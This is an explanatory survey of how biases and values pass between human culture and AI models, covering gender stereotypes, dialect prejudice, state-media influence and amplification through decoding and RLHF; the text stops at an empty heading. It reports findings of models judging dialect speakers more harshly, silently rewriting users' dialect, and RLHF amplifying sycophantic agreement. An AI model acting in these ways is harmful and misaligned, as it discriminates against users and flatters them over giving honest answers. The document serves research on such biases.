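# Value drift and the spread of biased norms among AI systems trained on human culture

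## How human culture reaches AI systems and comes back

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write from an enormous collection of text written by people. It picks up grammar and facts from that text, along with opinions, manners and prejudices. People then use the model to write stories, emails and web pages, which other people read, and companies collect the web pages to train the next model. Values can therefore pass from people to machines and back, and they can change along the way. Value drift is any cumulative change, good or bad, in the values that a system or population shows, measured from a stated starting point.

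### One stereotype, followed round the circuit

The stereotype that a nurse is a woman exaggerates a real pattern. Women make up 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States, according to the 2025 labour statistics that *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) compares with AI-made images, but the stereotype leaves out the other 12.7%.

Human culture first reaches AI systems through web text. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for 220 occupations. They sampled 100,000 documents for each and counted words like "she" and "him" in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones, notably those in care work, running a home and support roles. They then gave neutral openings ("On a typical day, the nurse ...") to OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma. The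 proportions of men and women in its continuations closely matched those in the data, though women were slightly rarer.

The next step is the model's answer to a user. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, for short life stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying their gender. Compared with an artist, the odds that the person was a woman were 7.4 times as high for a nurse and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

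The user may paste such a story onto a website, or may write something with the model's help. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested the second route. In the experiment, 123 students wrote career plans for a fictional graduate, whose male and female biographies differed only in name and pronouns. A classifier then scored the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent, goal-directed or high-achieving. Without AI, the plans for men scored 0.117 higher than the plans for women. With an assistant that the researchers had secretly told to follow gender stereotypes, the gap was 0.242. This shows that an assistant's bias can pass into what people write with it, but because the researchers planted the bias, the experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect is in ordinary use. A third group used a neutral assistant and had the smallest gap,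 0.032, which suggests that writing with AI can also weaken a stereotype.

Published pages then become training data for later models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two years before 2025. It was lowest on the best-connected sites (11.6%) and highest on small, rarely linked ones (27.5%), so how much AI text a later model learns from will depend on which parts of the web its developers favour.

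AI output can also influence later models without being published. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes how this happens in hiring. A biased recommendation shapes a decision, which produces a biased outcome that ends up in the text and feedback data for the next model.

This evidence supports the links individually, but there is much less evidence for the whole loop. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online, where the same loop has run for longer. It reports that the available data usually record what users chose but not what the system had just recommended to them, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. Researchers therefore mostly model the loop and use data to check parts of the model.

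### How a language model is made, and where values get in

OLMo 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, published the data and the intermediate versions as well as the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training.

In pretraining, the model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), mostly from crawled web pages, and learns to predict each token from those before it. Suppose that after the words "the nurse picked up" the next word is "her" in a share *q* of cases and "his" in the rest, and that the model gives "her" the probability *p*. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The average penalty is therefore −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* =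 *q*. So the model does best by reproducing the patterns in the text, whether they reflect facts about nurses or only the habits of people who write about them.

Values enter here through the choice of text. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that Common Crawl, the web archive most developers draw from, was about 42% English in late 2025, followed by Russian at 6.5%. Servers in the United States hosted about half the content in one filtered version of the archive. Developers then delete duplicates and repeat the documents they rate as better, so their idea of good writing also affects the training data. A shorter stage, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, much of it mathematics and code.

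The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For OLMo 3, this begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate about 2.1 million example answers. Preference tuning then uses about 150,000 pairs of answers to train the model towards the answer marked as better in each pair. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a correct result earns a reward. Both figures come from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused OLMo 3's post-training recipe.

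Whoever writes the training examples and ranks the pairs of answers puts values into the model, and can do so without meaning to. In the preference data for the older OLMo 7B, Thaler and colleagues found a smaller imbalance between male and female words in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). That difference could push the model towards writing about women even if nobody was rating the answers on gender.

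Gadhia and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage in OLMo 3. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model's chance were 50%, the last figure would raise it to about 76%. The uncertainty ranges of the three figures overlap considerably, so the evidence for a rise over the base model is stronger than the evidence for a rise from one stage to the next. The ranking of occupations barely changed, with nurses still at the female end and carpenters at the male end. The cause of the rise is unclear, because female words outnumbered male ones in the fine-tuning data by only 7.7% and most of the occupations appeared there mainly with men.

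The first step was the largest, which is consistent with results from two other model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed them through post-training and found that fine-tuning generally sets the values a model expresses, and that later preference tuning rarely changes them much.

Some developers also write their values down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long statement of principles in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and the company can train later versions of Claude on the results. Anthropic has also experimented with training on fictional stories and on documents about who Claude is. Part of the circuit therefore runs inside the company, from one model to its successor, without passing through published text. Human culture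 is still present in this part. Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that they describe the model with words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect its reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text it was trained on.

### Culture as something that evolves

Long before language models, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* set out much of the theory of how ideas spread by copying. As *Memetic Capture* (2026) summarises their view, beliefs, practices and values are variants that compete and replicate, and some are better than others at spreading and lasting. On this account, culture is information that can affect behaviour and that individuals get from one another rather than work out alone or inherit genetically.

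Three processes make culture evolve. Variation means that a population has different traits. For example, some people picture a nurse as a woman and some do not. Transmission occurs when a trait passes from one individual to another by observation or teaching, usually with some loss. Selection occurs when some variants spread more than others because of their characteristics. Traits can also become common or die out through luck in who copies whom, which is called random drift.

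In this theory, the tendencies that make learners copy selectively are called transmission biases. A content bias favours certain material whoever offers it. In experiments where people pass stories down a line, for example, threatening and disgusting details survive well. A majority bias favours what is common. In its strict form, called conformist transmission, a learner is more likely to adopt a majority view than if they copied someone at random. If 60% of the people around a conformist hold a view, the conformist's chance of adopting it is higher than 60%. A prestige bias favours respected or successful sources, so a famous doctor's view of nursing spreads further than a porter's.

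*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats these biases as largely learned from culture. If that is right, models could also learn them from text. There is some sign that they do, since models reproduce the human bias towards negative and threatening information.

That last observation comes from *Machine culture*, a 2023 article in which Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues brought AI into this theory. They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argue that machines now take part in all three processes.

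The article's example of variation is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had practised against itself, and in the second game it played a move, move 37, that it gave a human player a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. By the article's measure, professional play had hardly improved since 1950 and then improved suddenly. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also invented new ones that neither people nor AlphaGo had played before. A later experiment narrows the claim. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), groups of people preserved a machine's strategy when it was hard to find unaided, possible to learn and clearly better than the alternatives.

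Chatbots are an example of transmission, since they pass on what they absorbed. Many models assume a gender for nurses and doctors, and this assumption can end up in the text when someone asks a model to polish a draft. Recommender systems are an example of selection. A recommender system adds nothing new but determines which items people see, and therefore which they can copy. People in turn select AI systems when they choose one over another, a point that *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also makes.

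The framework is useful for organizing the subject, but less secure as a set of findings. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of effects on culture "tentative conjectures", and they consider how much cultural change is due to algorithms an open problem. AlphaGo is also an unusual case. A Go program can discover moves by playing, because the rules determine who won, whereas language models mainly learn to reproduce what people have written. For a stereotype about nurses, then, transmission and selection probably matter more than invention.

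### Values, norms, conventions and three kinds of bias

A value is a lasting preference about what matters, which a person holds or a model shows consistently in its answers and choices. A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem, where a different norm could have worked equally well. For example, English speakers call the job of caring for patients "nursing", but another word would work just as well if everyone used it.

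Bias is a systematic lean in judgements away from some baseline. Researchers use the truth, the training data or an even split as the baseline, and the three can give different results.

Whether a model's answer is biased depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model is asked what share of American nurses are women and correctly answers 87%. The answer is unbiased relative to the true figure, but it is 37 points above an even split. If 95% of the nurses in the training data were women, the answer is also less skewed than the data. The model has not expressed a value or followed a norm by reporting a number correctly.

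About 87% of nurses are women, so a model that makes the nurse in every story a woman will match a real nurse, picked at random, 87% of the time. A model that wrote men and women in their true proportions would match only about 78% of the time (0.873² + 0.127²). Yet a thousand stories from the first model would contain no male nurses, so the best guess about each individual produces a false picture of the profession. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found the same pattern in six image generators, which depicted every nurse as a woman.

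A model asked for career advice might steer Anna towards nursing and Adam towards engineering, even though their records are identical. If it does this consistently, it shows a preference about who should do what, which is a value. When people come to expect such choices of one another, that expectation is a norm. Accurate statistics can contribute to both the value and the norm without justifying either.

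Even the direction of a bias can depend on what it is measured against. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) collected AI-written stories about 106 occupations and found that women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 of them, while men did so in only 5. Compared with an even split, the stories lean strongly towards women. But the ranking of occupations by their share of women still follows the old stereotypes. Labour statistics do not settle which comparison is right either, and Gadhia and colleagues use them as a reference point, not as a target for models.

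### What counts as a population

Evolution happens to populations, and a population of AI systems can take several forms. It can be the many copies of one model that a company runs at the same time, or successive versions of a model, each learning partly from text that its predecessors wrote. It can also be the models of different companies, which learn from much the same web text, or a group of agents (AI programs that act on their own) that exchange messages and may settle on habits none of them began with.

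A thousand copies of one model are easy to mistake for a thousand individuals. They all run on the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, and differ only in their instructions, what they have read during the current task, and chance, since a model picks each word partly at random. Copy *i*'s answer can be written as *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *b* is the bias built into the weights and *e*ᵢ is random variation. Averaging over *n* copies shrinks the random variation in proportion to 1/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. Averaging over *n* people who formed their opinions separately would also shrink their personal biases.

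Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies provide about as much independent information as two people whose errors are uncorrelated. The 1,280 stories per occupation in the OLMo 3 study are therefore good evidence about one model at four stages of training, but they can't stand in for stories by 1,280 different authors.

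Copies of a model that share the same weights can still behave differently if their instructions differ. Both assistants in the student experiment were the same Llama model with different instructions. When Hossain and colleagues had the model write career plans by itself, 59% of the sentences about women were agentic under the neutral instructions and 29% under the biased ones. But copies with the same instructions will tend to make the same mistake in every conversation where it can arise, so adding more copies to a vote will not correct it.

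## Inherited prejudice: what models take from human text

A model inherits a bias when it is biased in the same direction as its training data, and to about the same degree. If the model's bias is stronger, the excess is bias amplification, which the next section covers. Inheritance is judged against the training data, so an inherited bias may or may not match the world. OLMo 7B is a clear case because Thaler and colleagues could count male and female words in both its training text and its continuations. Most developers keep their data private, so researchers usually have to infer inheritance from a resemblance between a model's answers and what people write or believe. The evidence is stronger if someone changes the training text and the model's answers change with it.

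### How prediction creates associations

A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until they help to predict the surrounding words. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "nurse" and "midwife", end up with similar vectors because similar numbers work for both. What the model has learned about one word then carries over to the other, even in sentences that never occurred in the data. If the text mostly refers to nurses as "she", the vector for "nurse" moves towards the vectors for female words.

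In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a way to measure these associations, the Word Embedding Association Test. They based it on a test in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words, as *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains. It needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as two groups of occupations, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as male and female words. The closeness of two vectors is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The association of a word *w* is

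*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = (mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A*) − (mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*)

and the size of the bias is

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the target words).

Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, which show how often a word appears near "he" and near "she". Let "he" be (1, 0) and "she" be (0, 1). If "engineer" is (3, 1), its cosine is 0.95 with "he" and 0.32 with "she", so the difference, *s*, is 0.63. If "carpenter" is (2, 1), "teacher" is (1, 2) and "nurse" is (1, 3), their scores are 0.45, −0.45 and −0.63. "Engineer" and "carpenter" average 0.54, while "teacher" and "nurse" average −0.54. Dividing the difference between these averages by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.63, gives a *d* of about 1.7. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

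The test checks whether chance could explain a result by regrouping the target words and counting how often the difference is at least as large. There are six ways to choose which two of these four words go in the first group, and only the original grouping gives a difference this large. The probability is therefore one in six, far too high to rule out chance, so real tests use longer lists.

The original study used vectors built from 840 billion words of text, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019). Male words were closer to science than female words were. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same with larger word lists. Caliskan and her co-authors concluded that text holds "recoverable and accurate imprints" of historic biases, as quoted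 in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019). One limit of the test is that it mixes prejudices people state openly with ones they only imply, as *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out.

### An inherited association that is false

Many stereotypes are hard to check against the truth. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines one that census data can test, about the ages of men and women at work. US census data show no systematic age difference, yet women appeared younger than men across almost 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men were older in Google's images.

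Language models have learned the same association between gender and age. The researchers measured 3,495 social categories, from "intern" to "chairman of the board", in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. The more strongly the model associated a category with men, the more strongly it associated that category with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed a similar pattern.

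The researchers then had ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. For the same occupation, it made the women on average 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, each additional year of age helped men by 0.04 points more than women. That difference adds up to only 1.2 points over thirty years, so it would matter mainly when many applicants have almost the same score. Young women scored higher than young men, so the model was not simply marking women down.

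### Overt and covert prejudice

The names given to ChatGPT showed whether an applicant was a man or a woman. A model can also show covert prejudice, which is bias that appears when the prompt only hints at a group, for example through dialect. Overt prejudice is bias in how a model describes a group that the prompt explicitly mentions.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, studied African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. Their material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers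 put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. An adjective's score is the average of

log [*p*(adjective | African American English) / *p*(adjective | Standard American English)].

If "lazy" is twice as likely after the African American English version, it scores log 2, or about 0.69. The speaker's race never appears in the prompt.

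The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The researchers also tested hypothetical decisions, using twelve versions of five models. The models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist, than with jobs such as cook or guard. In trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American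 English. The gaps matter more than the percentages, because no court would decide a case on one tweet.

Hofmann and colleagues examined how post-training affects prejudice by comparing GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable), the average rating of the overt adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the covert ones moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

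They argue that people recognise open racism, so developers filter it out of the data and raters mark it down. Far fewer people notice prejudice against a dialect, and developers did not test for it. This is plausible, since feedback can only discourage behaviour that someone marks as wrong, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also suggests that safety training mainly teaches models to react to explicit labels. Haq and Saldías sent the same requests to Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, either adding a line in which the user said he was a Black man or writing the instruction in African American English. Stating the identity led to more refusals. With the dialect, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion. They tested only one wording per dialect, so some of the effect may come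 from that particular phrase.

### Do later models still show it?

Newer models still show the covert prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found in earlier ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When they saw one tweet at a time, most of the differences were small to moderate. Articulation showed one of the largest, with an effect size of 0.59 to 0.69 in favour of Standard American English. When the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, the differences generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

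Language models show prejudice in German as well as English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) tested ten models on seven German dialects. Its scale runs from −1, for a model that always goes against the stereotype, to 1, for one that always follows it. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking dialect texts with words like "uneducated", and 0.91 for matching writers with jobs that need more or less education. Standard German with random errors generally produced less bias than dialect did, so the models were not just reacting to unusual spelling. In job matching and similar decisions, the larger model in a family showed more bias against dialect texts in all 22 comparisons with a significant difference.

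Both studies' results on explicit labels conflict with those of Hofmann and colleagues. In German, naming a dialect usually produced more bias than using it. Kondapally and colleagues found this mainly when models compared two tweets side by side. The results probably conflict because the later studies named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group. Raters have probably corrected many more insults about African Americans than about people who write in Bavarian.

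Dialect also affects how models help people write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, by giving them the beginnings of real tweets and a choice of endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six leaned towards Standard American English even after text in African American English, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. A model like this will tend to replace a user's dialect when it finishes or edits their text, in effect applying a norm about proper English that the user never asked for.

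### Whose values do models inherit?

Models also pick up views about religion, family and politics, which differ between countries. Researchers can look for these views by giving a model texts that express strong values and checking whether it alters those values, or by comparing its answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions.

The first approach goes back to 2022, when Rebecca Johnson and six colleagues gave GPT-3 value-laden texts in several languages. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) re-examines the data and presents cases in which the model altered or inverted the original values. In the chapter's title, Johnson describes the machine as having "an American accent". The examples highlight texts whose values changed, so they do not show how often this happens, and Johnson now calls the evidence exploratory.

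Johnson also made a more systematic comparison during an internship at Google, using PaLM, a 2022 model. She turned survey questions into several differently worded prompts, averaged the probabilities that PaLM gave to each answer, and compared them with the answers people gave in each country. She measured the distance between two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are each answer's shares in the two sets. The divergence is zero if the sets are identical. If 80% of a country says yes and a model gives yes a probability of 50%, the divergence of the country's answers from the model's is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

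PaLM's answers about whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. So a model from an American company may not express American values on every question. But PaLM's answers also depended on the wording. Asking how *unimportant* religion was, instead of how important, could change the result, and an answer that changes with the phrasing is weak evidence of a value. PaLM is also several generations old, and *Value Drifts* found that fine-tuning largely sets the values that newer models express. Johnson's results are therefore more useful for learning how to measure values than for learning what current assistants believe.

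### State-controlled media in the training data

The same model can give different political answers in different languages, partly because it learned each language from different text. In some countries, the government controls much of that text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) examines how this control affects language models in six linked studies, with China as the main case.

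Researchers searched CulturaX, a public multilingual training set, for news scripted by the Chinese state and for articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of those they searched. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Commercial models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that similar material was in their training data.

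To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave an open-weight model extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. Scripted state news made its answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. Other state media had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web pages had the weakest. This is direct evidence of inheritance, because the researchers chose the text and compared the results. The experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is when state media make up a small share of a much larger training set.

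The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. When people compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the split was close to even. Zuckerman reports in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* that the study found a similar bias in Japanese and Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese.

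The pattern also appeared across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their official language. The models' answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Still, together with the training experiment, it means that a model's answers in a language are a poor guide to what speakers of that language think.

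### Is a model just a mirror of society?

People do discriminate by dialect, so the objection to this research that models merely mirror society's prejudice is partly right. Hofmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners heard a speaker give an alibi, and judged the speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in African American English. But there are at least three points between society and a finished model where some people count for more than others, so the model doesn't reflect everyone equally.

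Online text depends partly on who writes it. Guilbeault and colleagues note that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male, and the age gap their study found online does not exist in the census. The state media study shows that a government can also influence the text.

Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues, who found that automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, though its speakers are nearly a tenth of the US population. Some of this gap would exist without filters, since much of the data comes from other countries and many speakers use Standard American English for formal writing, but the filters widen it.

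Bias can also come from the people who rate answers during post-training. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the raters' choices, and use its scores to train the assistant. According to Haq and Saldías, Mire and colleagues found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English, often scored texts without it higher, and steered conversations towards the mainstream variety. Raters who spoke the dialect might have made different choices. But a reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, so some of this bias may come from web text.

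The results can also differ from what surveys have found in people. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but in the word-association task, Bui and colleagues found that models more often linked them with "unfriendly" in 9 of the 14 cases with a significant result. The same models followed the human view when they had to make decisions.

The dialect study has a more extreme example. Psychologists asked Americans which adjectives they associated with African Americans in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, and the answers grew more favourable over time. The models' covert adjectives were closest to those from 1933, but even less favourable. For four of the five models, the overt adjectives were more favourable than those in any of the surveys. None of the surveys found both sets of views in the same public. Part of the contrast may come from the method, though, because surveys record what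 people are willing to say openly. It would be fairer to compare the covert adjectives with those chosen by people who hear the two dialects without knowing the experiment's purpose.

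## Bias amplification: when the model is more biased than its data

Researchers can measure bias amplification, the excess over what a model inherits, as a difference:

amplification = model's lean − data's lean,

with both leans measured in the same direction and from the same baseline. Suppose that women are 66% of the people cooking in a set of photographs, and that a model labels 84% of the cooks in similar photographs as women. The data lean 16 points from an even split and the model leans 34, so the amplification is 18 points. A result of zero would be pure inheritance, and a negative one would mean that the model had weakened the bias.

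The cooking figures come from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), the first well-known measurement of bias amplification. The researchers tested a program that identified activities in photographs and who was doing them. Activities' lean toward men or women grew by 5 points on average, and by 7.2 points for activities that already leaned at least 70% one way, though fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The researchers then forced the proportions of men and women in the program's answers to stay close to those in the training data, which removed about 40% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy.

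A model's mistakes amplify a bias only if they mostly go in the same direction as the bias. If a model mixed up men and women at random in 20% of the photographs, it would label about 60% of the cooks as women, which is closer to an even split than the data is.

A model can also have biases that its training data contradict. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a model for medical text and reports that 65.6% of the associations it tested contradicted the medical notes the model was trained on. The audit counts this as amplification, but "new bias" would be a better name. The bias may also come from other text, since ClinicalBERT builds on a general model already trained on books and Wikipedia.

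### Choosing the likelier answer

Suppose that people label groups of faces as "more sad" or "more happy", that 53% of the labels are "more sad", and that nothing in the pictures helps to predict the label. A model that aims to match as many labels as possible should answer "more sad" every time, which turns a 53 to 47 split in the data into a 100 to 0 split in its answers. It will be right 53% of the time, while a model that answered at random, in the same proportions as the labels, would be right 50.2% of the time. For the same reason, a model matches the most real nurses by making every nurse a woman.

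Usually the pictures contain some information, so the model can use the evidence where it is clear and predict the more common label where it is not. Noisier data should therefore produce more amplification.

Sampling avoids this problem if the model is well calibrated, which means that answers it gives a probability of 53% are right 53% of the time. Sampling picks each answer at random with the probability the model gave it, so "more sad" comes up 53% of the time, as in the data. Language models usually have a setting called the temperature, *T*, which allows behavior between sampling and always choosing the more likely answer. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 53 to 47. At 0.5 it becomes 56 to 44, at 0.1 it is 77 to 23, and close to zero the program almost always picks the more likely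 answer.

Image generators also sample, so they should roughly reproduce the proportions in their data, but at first sight Stable Diffusion does not. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared its pictures of people in 62 occupations with the training images whose captions named those occupations. The generated pictures leaned 12.6 points further towards one gender.

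Most of this gap came from the wording of the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, against 30% for male mechanics. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", didn't mention gender. Women appeared in 25% of all the training images of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated. When the researchers compared the generated images only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, the amplification fell to 4.4 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it was 0.7 points.

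So Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced its data, although a user who types "engineer" still gets fewer women than the training images contain. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that AI systems amplify bias and don't just reflect it, because studies typically find that their outputs exaggerate it. Some of those studies may have the same flaw if they compared prompts with training text of a different kind.

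Other studies compare a model with the world instead of its training data, so they can't show whether the model or the data caused the difference. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used the American workforce as its baseline. The image generators it tested generally showed too many men. In jobs held mostly by women, Stable Diffusion models therefore reduced the real imbalance more often than they increased it.

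### Rewards that sharpen a preference

Post-training can amplify a bias even if the program samples its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant on a reward model's scores, developers subtract a penalty to stop the assistant from changing too much. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new answers and its old ones. The best possible result under this rule is

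new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

For two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If A's reward is higher by β, the odds rise by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) to 4.08 to 1, a split of about 80 to 20. With a gap of 2β, the split would be 92 to 8. If B's reward were higher by β instead, A would fall to 36%. Training thus strengthens whichever answer the reward favours, even if the model originally gave it less often.

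The reward gap usually comes from people's ratings. In the standard method, if a share *p* of raters prefers A, the gap is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out how this affects the trained model. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, if 80% of raters prefer A, a model that began with no preference ends up giving A 99.9999% of the time. A 53 to 47 split among raters would become 77 to 23, the same result as a temperature of 0.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" because the minority's preference virtually disappears.

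Real training may stop well short of the ideal end point these figures describe, but the effect still appears in practice. When Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model on preference data and asked it for short stories about a doctor, it kept reusing the same name and gender. But reward-based training probably doesn't explain the increase in female characters in OLMo 3, because most of that increase came before preference tuning.

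Real answers also vary in quality, so a behaviour can become more common even if it usually gets a low reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average of exp(reward/β) than answers that don't. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the user and half disagree. Every disagreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth gets 3. Agreeing answers have the lower average reward, and with β at 2 they fall to 45% of all answers. With β at 0.5, the few high-reward answers dominate the average of exp(reward/β), and agreement rises to 85%.

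Rewarding a model for true answers can correct its bias. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) looked at problems where a model's most common answer was wrong but it sometimes found the right one. Rewarding correct answers made them more likely, while rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer made that answer even more common. Questions about norms often have no answer key, so the reward has to come from people's judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that if a systematic error in those judgements raises an answer's reward, training multiplies that answer's odds in the same way.

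Slocum and colleagues propose controlling the variety of a model's answers separately from how far the model may move from its starting point. One setting makes the answers match the proportions of the raters' preferences, provided the model began with no preference. In practice, a setting between that one and the usual one worked best. Pairs of raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data they used, and much of this is probably random error, which favouring the majority helps to cancel. But if the raters disagree because their values differ, favouring the majority removes a minority's view.

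### A loop between people and a network

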